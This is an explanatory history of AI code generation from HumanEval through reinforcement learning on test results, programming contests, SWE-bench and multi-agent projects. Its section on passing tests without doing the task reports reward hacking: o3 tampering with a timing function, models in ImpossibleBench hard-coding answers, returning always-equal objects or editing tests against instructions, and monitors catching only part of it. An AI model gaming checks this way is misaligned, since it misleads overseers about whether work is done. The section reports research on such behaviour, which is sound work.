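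GPT-4 performed far worse than AlphaCode in programming contests, though it had neither AlphaCode's specialised training nor its mass sampling. Its Codeforces rating of 392 put it in the bottom 5%. On the practice site LeetCode, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. DeepMind soon moved to general-purpose models as well. AlphaCode 2, which used the company's Gemini model, was a significant improvement on the original, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025).

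Some of GPT-4's success on older programming problems probably came from having them in its training data. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) compared its results on Codeforces problems published before and after its training data ended. Among the older problems, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, even after the analysis controlled for difficulty, but presence on GitHub made no measurable difference for the newer ones. If well-known problems were just easier, the link should have appeared in both groups.

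### EvalPlus and the ceiling of HumanEval

HumanEval's tests were also too weak. Li and colleagues read 50 programs that had passed them and judged 30% to be wrong. The programs came from a small model that had made 200 attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs more chances to pass by luck. The share would probably be lower for a stronger model making one attempt.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured the effect across 26 models with a system called EvalPlus. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution to each problem and asked for inputs that might expose mistakes. They then altered these inputs automatically, much as a fuzzer does, to produce about 1,000 more. A model's program failed if its output differed from that of the reference solution on any valid input. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to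 764, and scores dropped:

| Model (one attempt per problem) | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4's 88.4% is higher than the 67.0% in OpenAI's report because OpenAI had tested an earlier version that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues emphasise that two openly available models, WizardCoder and Phind, overtook ChatGPT under the stricter tests. But WizardCoder led by only two problems out of 164, and Phind by six, so the new ranking is uncertain too.

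One incorrect program that passed the original tests was meant to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The quality of the tests mattered more than their number, since a selection of about 16 per problem lowered the scores almost as much as the full collection.

Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11%. One was supposed to check dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets.

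With HumanEval's original tests, GPT-4 failed only 19 problems, about as many as had faulty reference solutions. In 2024 the leading models scored above 90%. At that level, the margin of error on 164 problems is nearly five percentage points either way, so HumanEval could no longer separate the best models. Its problems and answers had also been on GitHub since 2021, where developers of later models collected training data, so writing the problems by hand had protected only the first models from contamination. MBPP, a similar set of short exercises, had the same weaknesses. GitHub's engineers had earlier stopped using their own problem set once OpenAI's models solved more than 90% of it. Contest problems lasted longer as a test because new ones appear every week and the hardest were still far too hard for the models.

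### Hüttel's objection

Results like these led some computer scientists to predict the end of programming. Hüttel (2025) argued against this prediction in *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*. The argument relies on computational complexity, which concerns how much time or memory a problem needs, rather than on undecidability, the kind of limit that Rice's theorem describes.

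Producing a correct program from a specification is hard even in very simple settings. In 1979 Richard Statman proved that, for a minimal programming language, deciding whether any program has a given type is PSPACE-complete. A type specifies the kinds of input a program takes and the kind of output it returns. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most researchers expect them to need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the specification. If a specification of n symbols needs 2ⁿ steps, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to handle one of 100 symbols. Hüttel argues that synthesis from English must be at least as hard, because English can express anything that a formal specification language can.

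This is a good argument against a tool that produces a correct program for every specification that has one. But it concerns the worst cases, which can be very unlike ordinary programming. One example is a request for a program that does nothing except print the password behind a given cryptographic hash, a scrambled form designed to be infeasible to reverse. The request is short and the answer is easy to check, but writing the program requires cracking the hash. Human programmers can write software even though they can't do that either.

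A language model avoids the exponential search because its output doesn't have to be correct every time. It does a limited amount of work for each token, and a user who can reliably check the result can try again if it is wrong. AlphaCode discarded more than 99% of its programs, and its results were still competitive with people's.

The objection is stronger where checking is weak. About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed HumanEval's original tests failed the stricter ones, and a user with only the original tests would have accepted them. *Empirical Computation* (2025) proposes a field of research around this problem, including how to estimate whether a model's answer is correct for a type of problem or a single case. Hüttel accepts that language models can be useful to programmers, and sees a possible role for them when developers and users discuss what a piece of software should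 do.

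## Training models on the results of running their code, 2022 to 2026

Codex learned to write likely code, whether or not it worked. AlphaCode's software ran the programs only to choose which ones to submit, not to train the model. From 2022 onwards, researchers increasingly ran the code during training and used the test results as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### One training step

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, and a large training run produces millions of answers. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts chat replies, whose quality is partly a matter of taste, with mathematics and code, where a correct answer can earn 1 and a wrong one 0. Once a problem has tests, a computer can score the answers without anyone reading them. The model can also learn from solutions that no person has written down.

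*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training software compares each answer's reward with their average.

Suppose the model writes four programs and only the first passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each program's advantage, which is +0.75 for the first program and −0.25 for each of the others. The software then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.43, which turns the advantages into +1.73 and −0.58. In general, for a program with reward *r*ᵢ,

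*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make programs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Every token in a program gets the same advantage, even tokens that did not affect the result. Over many programs, the effects on those tokens tend to cancel out. Two other terms in the formula limit how much a single step can change the model and how far the model can drift from an earlier version of itself.

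If three of the four programs had passed, each pass would have earned only +0.25 before normalisation, and the failure −0.75. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. Training on very hard problems is therefore inefficient. DeepSeek used groups of 16, and a model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in only about 15% of such groups.

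DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first model of this kind, for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which comes to about 5.3 million answers over the whole run. The questions covered mathematics and other subjects as well as code.

### From CodeRL to DeepSeek-R1

Early systems had less to work with. CompCoder, from 2022, rewarded programs that compiled, according to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023). A midpoint function that always returns 5 would earn that reward. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, used unit tests instead, with four levels of reward:

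- −1.0 if the program does not compile
- −0.6 if it crashes
- −0.3 if it runs but fails a test
- +1.0 if it passes every test

CodeRL (2022) scored each new program by subtracting the reward of a baseline program, which the model wrote by always choosing the most likely token. A program that crashed had a reward of −0.6, and one that ran but failed a test had a reward of −0.3. If the baseline crashed and the new program failed a test, the new program scored −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training made it more likely even though it was wrong. A second network, the critic, predicted the test result from the program's text and set how much each token counted in training.

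Le and colleagues tested CodeRL on APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites, half of them reserved for testing. Their model, with 770 million parameters, solved 2.69% of the test problems in one attempt, and 0.75% of those at competition level. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and ordinary fine-tuning on the same collection, solved 1.82% of the test problems. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 0.92%, but it had not been fine-tuned on APPS. CodeRL also started from a newly pretrained model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward.

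Much larger gains came when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models that write out a long line of reasoning before they answer. El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, tested these models in simulated Codeforces contests that took place after the models' training data ended:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
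| GPT-4o, without this training | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, choosing among many programs | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

El-Kishky and colleagues attribute o3's jump in performance to further reinforcement learning, but give few details of the rewards or training, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

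DeepSeek published far more about its methods. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher calling the resulting model "quite influential". For code, the reward gave equal weight to the results from a compiler and a set of tests, and to whether the model put its reasoning and its answer in the right places. DeepSeek did not use a critic like CodeRL's. A critic has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is difficult when the model may later abandon what it has written, and the critic can be as large as the model it judges.

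R1-Zero learned without worked examples of reasoning and reached a Codeforces rating of 1444. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 reached a rating of 2029, above 96.3% of competitors. It also solved 65.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, compared with 50.0% for R1-Zero.

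These abilities came partly from the underlying model's earlier training. Guo and colleagues note that its training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They suggest that this let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

R1 improved much less on real software. It resolved 49.2% of the problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to having used little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because testing a change to a large project takes a long time.

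Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided that delay by not running the code. They gave a model from Meta's Llama 3 family a problem report and the relevant files, and compared its change with the one the developers had adopted. The reward was the similarity of the two texts, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer had the wrong format. Rewarding only exact matches hardly worked, because the model almost never produced one.

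The model trained with SWE-RL solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but it needed 500 attempts per problem and chose among them using tests it had written. In a simpler comparison, each model received the right files and had one attempt. The original Llama model solved 5.4% of the problems, a version fine-tuned on examples solved 29.6%, and the SWE-RL version solved 34.8%. Formatting probably explains most of the gap between the original and SWE-RL versions, since only 12.2% of the original model's answers had the required format. The SWE-RL version's five-point lead over the fine-tuned version is better evidence that reinforcement learning helped.

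SWE-RL also improved the model's mathematics, which was not part of this training. The model's score on one test rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but the original model scored 70.9% when the researchers relaxed the formatting rules, so the real gain was about three points.

Similarity to a reference solution is a poor substitute for tests because working code can look different from the reference. BLEU was a poor way to score programs for the same reason. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage solutions that work but look different. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends similarity only as a supplement to running the code.

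### What long reasoning adds

A model that answers immediately must write its first line of code before it has worked out the rest. If it reasons first, it can write down intermediate results, try a method on a small case, and start again if it finds an error. Each extra token also gives the model more computation to work on the problem. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although the reward did not favour length, and the model increasingly checked its work and considered alternatives.

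Many contest problems have a slow solution that is easy to get right and a fast one that is harder. El-Kishky and colleagues report that o3, which could run code while it reasoned, often wrote both for such problems and compared their outputs on small random inputs. Sketch, by contrast, had needed a programmer to supply the slow version. Comparing the two programs can still miss faults that appear only on large inputs, such as the overflow in the midpoint function, or a misunderstanding that affects both programs.

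The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) shows how much of the earlier systems' hand-built machinery this training could replace. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for easier versions of a problem and a limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in 2024 under the contestants' rules. The system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by their outputs much as AlphaCode had done, and scored 213 points, placing near the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. This means the system had often generated good programs but failed to select them for submission.

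OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, and the software submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate.

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute. In NVIDIA's tests on the 2025 olympiad, GLM-5.2, a leading open model, wrote an average of about 86,000 tokens per answer. Guo and colleagues found that R1 sometimes reasoned for too long about simple questions.

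### The contests of 2025 and 2026

At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in Baku in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems (The Decoder, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) announced a gold-medal result for an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved. OpenAI's system solved all 12, which would have earned first place (The Decoder, 2025). According to Willison (2025), GPT-5 solved 11 of them and an experimental model solved the hardest. He also reports that OpenAI's system could run code but had no internet access.

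In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) passed the 2025 IOI gold-medal threshold of 438.3 points with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. They used it to generate a great many programs and selected among them.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA system outscored the top human contestant on the 2026 IOI problems. The system attempted them during the IOI, before they became public, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The top contestant scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12. The system kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it.

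The system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten different ones, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it chose ten programs from 1,000. It used up to 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful processors, so it had far more computing power than the contestants. Five later runs with a standard version of the method averaged 521.72 but ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the system would not beat the top contestant every time.

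Reinforcement learning contributed less to this result than the earlier history might suggest. Ficek and colleagues lacked the resources to use it on contest problems for their large model, so they fine-tuned that model on reasoning written by GLM-5.2. They tried both methods on a smaller model. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning raised its share of the 2025 IOI points from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 percentage points. Thirty steps of reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning raised the share to only 24.9%.

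These figures apply to one training budget and to models that had a stronger model to copy. The large model also started from a version that NVIDIA had trained by reinforcement learning on answers a computer could check. DeepSeek likewise used R1's reasoning to train smaller models. A model can therefore benefit from another model's reinforcement learning.

### Building the training tasks

Contest problems are self-contained, but developers have to assemble training tasks from real software. They usually start with a past change that fixed a reported bug. They restore the project to its state before the fix, install the other software it needs, and collect tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The model receives the bug report and the old code, and its reward depends on whether its code passes the tests. Developers call the combination of code, tools and tests an environment.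 DeepSeek used 8,000 such fixes from GitHub, along with 17,000 contest problems.

Wei and colleagues collected training data by copying 4.6 million projects from GitHub and extracting 24 million changes that developers had accepted. They removed changes made by automated accounts, empty changes and other unsuitable material, which left about 11 million. They also had to add files that the developers had not touched, because a model given only the files that needed changing learned to edit every file it was shown.

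But few of these changes come with an environment that runs. An old project may depend on software that is no longer available, and its tests may not cover the fault. This shortage was one reason Wei and colleagues used text similarity.

Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 contest problems but found only about 4,000 with dependable tests. They dropped those that regularly took more than five minutes to check, which left 3,219. The time limit matters because training runs so many checks. If every answer in R1-Zero's training had taken five minutes to test, each step would have needed 43 hours of machine time, and the whole run about 50 years. Splitting the tests across many machines would shorten the run, but the machine time would still cost money.

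The tests also have to be good. Codeforces and AtCoder, another contest site, do not publish all of their tests, so DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate test inputs for more than 7,000 problems from the two sites. The company discarded any test that known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed errors in known incorrect ones. Most real projects have no such set of correct and incorrect solutions for checking tests.

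Finally, the tasks have to match the model's ability. As the model improves, there are more tasks that it solves on every attempt, and it learns nothing more from them. Developers then need harder tasks, which tend to be slower to run and more difficult to test properly.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Training on tests rewards any program that passes, even one that doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the only test of a midpoint function gives it 2 and 8 and expects 5. Three of the model's four programs attempt a general solution and fail, while the fourth checks for those two numbers and returns 5. The fourth gets an advantage of +0.75, so training makes the model more likely to use such tricks.

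DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score R1's mathematics and code, because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks during long training runs. Tests are more dependable, but models can exploit them too. In one METR evaluation, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the function that measured how long its code took to run.

It is hard to tell a trick from an honest solution on an ordinary benchmark. The repairs that failed Ma and colleagues' added tests, for example, may have been tricks or honest mistakes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by making the tasks impossible. They changed tests to contradict the written description, for example by expecting 3 where the right answer was 2. They told the models to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any program that passed had broken the instructions.

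On SWE-bench tasks in which one test's expected answer had been altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. On LiveCodeBench tasks altered in the same way, which involve a single function, it passed 2.9%. In another version, Zhong and colleagues added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that, for example, the same call had to return both 4 and 5. GPT-5 passed 54% of these SWE-bench tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 about 50%. Some programs counted how often the function had run and changed the answer accordingly. Others returned an object that compared as equal to anything. Claude models mostly edited the tests, although they had been instructed not to.

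These rates were measured on tasks where no honest solution can pass, so they do not show how often models cheat in everyday work. The rates also come from finished models, so they do not show how much of the cheating reinforcement learning caused. Newer models did not always cheat more, as Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies, and each had limits:

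- **Clearer instructions.** On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the description and leave the tests alone, and 1% of the time with the strictest wording. For o3 the strictest wording left a rate of 33%, and on SWE-bench the wording mattered much less.
- **Restricted access.** Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored most of that performance and stopped the editing, though not the other tricks.
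- **A way out.** When models could flag a faulty task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

Developers can also have another language model check the work for cheating. In the same study, these monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where a change can span several files.

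## From single functions to whole repositories, 2023 to 2026

HumanEval and the programming contests pose self-contained problems, and each solution fits in one file. Most professional programmers work on existing software, where the hardest part may be finding the right ten lines among several hundred thousand. In 2023 researchers began to test language models on whole repositories, which hold all of a project's files and the history of its changes. That year's models could do almost none of this work. By 2026 the first benchmark was no longer an adequate test of the best models, and companies were running teams of agents on programs too long for anyone to read.

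### SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the tasks in *SWE-bench* from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge into the main code. They kept the merged requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then dropped any that did not make at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

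A model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the project as it stood before the fix. The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests, but the developers' fix changed only 33 lines on average. The model's change must pass hidden tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. It must also pass other tests, 51 in the median task, that check whether the rest of the program still works.

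No model of 2023 could read 438,000 lines at once, so a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the issues. In about two thirds of the tasks, the search had missed every file that needed changing. Returning about four times as much text improved the search but lowered Claude 2's score to 1.22%, because the model was poor at finding the faulty lines among so much other code.

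Finding the right place was only part of the difficulty. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the developers had changed, it resolved 4.8% of the issues, rising to 5.9% when they also hid everything more than 15 lines away from the developers' edits. Claude 2 had to write its whole change in a single attempt, in a strict format and without running anything. In the basic set-up, only 43% of its answers were in a form that the software could apply to the code.

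### The agent loop

An agent works in steps. At each step, the model writes some brief reasoning and one command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads before choosing the next command.

One SWE-bench issue comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The function that logs people in sends a query to the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The relevant code is:

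```
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
try:
    user = UserModel._default_manager.get_by_natural_key(username)
```

Some sites identify people by something other than a username, such as an email address, and the first two lines look for that. The last line queries the database. An agent's run might go like this:

1. It reads the issue, searches the project for `def authenticate`, and opens the file that contains the code above.
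2. It writes a short script that calls the function without a username and counts the queries. The count is 1, which confirms the report.
3. At the top of the function it adds `if username is None or password is None: return`.
4. The script now counts 0 queries. But when the agent runs the tests that came with the project, those that log in by email fail, because the function gives up before it looks for the email address.
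5. It moves the new line below the first two. The script and the tests pass, and the agent submits its change.

The developers put the same check in the same place. A model that had to answer in one go could easily have stopped at the third step.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, measured how much such a loop is worth. With the search program and a single answer, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had resolved 1.31% of SWE-bench. As an agent with tools designed for it, the same model resolved 12.47%. Yang and colleagues then varied the tools on a subset of 300 simpler issues:

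| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Search program picks the files, one answer | 2.7% |
| Agent with an ordinary command line | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without its editing command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent with search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent with whole files on view | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent without the check on edits | 15.0% |

SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. Its editing command replaces a range of lines, displays the result, and rejects a change that would introduce an obvious error such as a missing bracket. The search command lists where the matches are, or suggests a narrower search if there are more than 50. A version that showed matches one at a time, as many editors do for people, did worse than a version with no special search command (15.7%). With one-at-a-time results, the agent tended to look at every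 match until it ran out of budget or space for text.

Three percentage points on this subset is only nine issues, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The loop itself clearly had an effect, although it raised the average cost per resolved issue from 13 cents to $1.67.

A score of this kind measures a model and its tools together. Claude 3 Opus resolved almost three times as many issues as GPT-4 Turbo when each gave a single answer, but fewer when both used SWE-agent, whose designers had developed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Tools could not make up for a weak model. In about half of the failed runs, the agent submitted a fix that was wrong or too narrow. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and failed ones an average of 21, so Yang and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would help much.

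Later models, many of them trained by reinforcement learning on tests, could work with simpler tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, gives models little more than a command line and two ways of editing files. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the tools, test environment and token limits. Epoch AI also cuts off internet access and deletes each project's history from after the issue, so that agents can't look up the developers' fix.

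### Saturation of SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original tasks were unfair because their descriptions were too vague or their tests required something that wasn't in the issue. OpenAI therefore paid 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 that passed, and this subset became the standard test for new models.

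Scores on the benchmark rose quickly. The best models of early 2025 resolved between 40% and 52% of the issues, according to METR (2026). The record was 74.9% by about August 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 85.0% in experiments by Ma and colleagues.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons.

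For the first charge, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool show the types of variables, but the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't cover. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three separate problems, but the model received a description of only one.

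OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, still well above the 5% to 10% Epoch AI had estimated. If all 82 were impossible, no model could honestly score above about 84%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0%, so it must have passed at least a few of them, by a lucky guess or because it had seen the answer before.

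OpenAI found signs of the latter in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

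The Django login issue was one of these cases. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a short hint, but the model put the correct line at the top of the function, the same mistake as in the third step of the run described above. A model with this memory would have a large head start but would still need to run the tests.

The early evidence on contamination had been reassuring but limited. Jimenez and colleagues compared issues from before and after 2023 and found that most models performed about equally well on both. Claude 2, when given the right files, resolved 4.9% of the older issues and 4.2% of the newer ones. However, those models could solve hardly any of the tasks, and the benchmark was new. By 2026 its tasks and answers had been public for more than two years.

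Faulty tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it, and the net effect can differ between models. OpenAI did not publish a count of the contaminated tasks, so nobody can correct the old scores. The rise from 2% to about 50% is too large for these faults to explain, especially since the same models also improved on new contest problems, but a gap of a few points between leading models is weak evidence of which is better.

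### Passing tests and passing review

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, had released it in 2025 with tasks that require longer code changes, some of them drawn from private code. OpenAI searched it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. However, the benchmark still uses tests to score solutions.

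The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Some changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Newer Claude models improved mainly on long-windedness and following conventions, an area where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than the Claude models. After allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency, the share of changes they would merge was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. METR found weak signs that this gap was growing, but they disappeared when it counted only the best models of their time.

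The comparison was easy on the models because reviewers were told to overlook missing tests and the human versions of these changes averaged only 17 lines. In an earlier comparison, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the human versions averaged more than 500 lines. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that agents on those tasks often wrote code that worked but that the project could not use as it was, because it lacked tests or fell short on formatting or general quality.

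One of METR's findings seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one issue. This sample was small and came from three projects. The maintainers also rejected a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. Reviewers that strict will reject some correct work by models too, so METR's figure probably understates how often the tests reject valid changes.

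Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a list of criteria. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the remaining criteria earn weighted points. *Introducing FrontierCode* lists test quality, style and keeping to the scope of the request among the qualities graded.

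The instructions are deliberately informal, like a colleague's. A request may mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, and a thorough agent should fix both. The developers' original solutions were not always good enough. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and one automated audit found a security vulnerability in the merged version.

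In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led version 2.0 of the benchmark with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Two weeks later Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These are average scores, so 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. Version 2.0 separates models better than version 1.1 did. Eight models that had scored within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 were spread over 28 points on version 2.0, with Kimi K3 last at 17.7%.

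Open-source projects are unusual because their code and conventions are public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code licensed from companies, which is unlikely to have appeared in models' training data. One task is to fix a billing service that issues invoices without tax. Some businesses that use the service set their own tax rate, some need a rate for each buyer's address from an outside tax provider, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the provider rejects an address, the service must report the problem but still issue the invoice.

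Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and each of the eight systems attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%), GPT-6 Astra in 27 (33.8%) and the weakest system in 16.2%. The gap between the first two is too small to establish which is better. Ten tasks also can't represent the variety of company software, but the low scores fit the pattern on FrontierCode, where agents also have to work out unstated requirements.

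### Teams of agents

By 2026 developers were also putting many agents to work on a single project. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The coding company Cursor ran thousands of agents for a week to build a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that the result was almost entirely runnable, but that Cursor expected flaws and never meant outsiders to use it.

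The largest of these projects produced a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages that rely on much other mathematics. To check such a proof by computer, someone has to write out every step in a language such as Lean, including steps a mathematician would skip, and experts expected this to take years.

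In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean version, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It runs to 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally advised on which parts to do first.

Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of one another's work and stopped collaborating effectively. The team succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others at Columbia University had designed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind it, describes the main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent that cannot prove a statement directly can split it into smaller ones. Any other agent can then ask which unproved statements are ready and take one. Each statement and its proof have their own files, so agents can work at the same time without overwriting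 one another. Plain-language descriptions help them find and reuse existing work.

Two months later Anthropic repeated the job without Prove2Me or a researcher's advice. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first team, and produced a proof a seventh as long. The roughly two billion tokens it wrote would cost about $80,000 at Fable 5.2's list price, not counting the text it read.

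The second run had a better model, but it also had an easier start. Anthropic gave the agents 47 lemmas, or supporting results, that the first team had proved, and a list of 60 statements outlining the proof, which did part of the planning for them. Having more computers also helped, because when 100 agents had shared one, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart after it ran out of memory or other resources.

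### How much a checkable goal explains

Lean made this division of labour much easier. An agent can use another agent's theorem before anyone has proved it, because the statement specifies exactly what must be proved. Lean rejects a faulty proof at once, so an error in one piece does not spread to the rest. Lean also checks the whole 13-million-line proof, so people need only confirm that its final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic used a separate program to compare that one-line statement with the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. Most software has no such agreed statement of what it should do.

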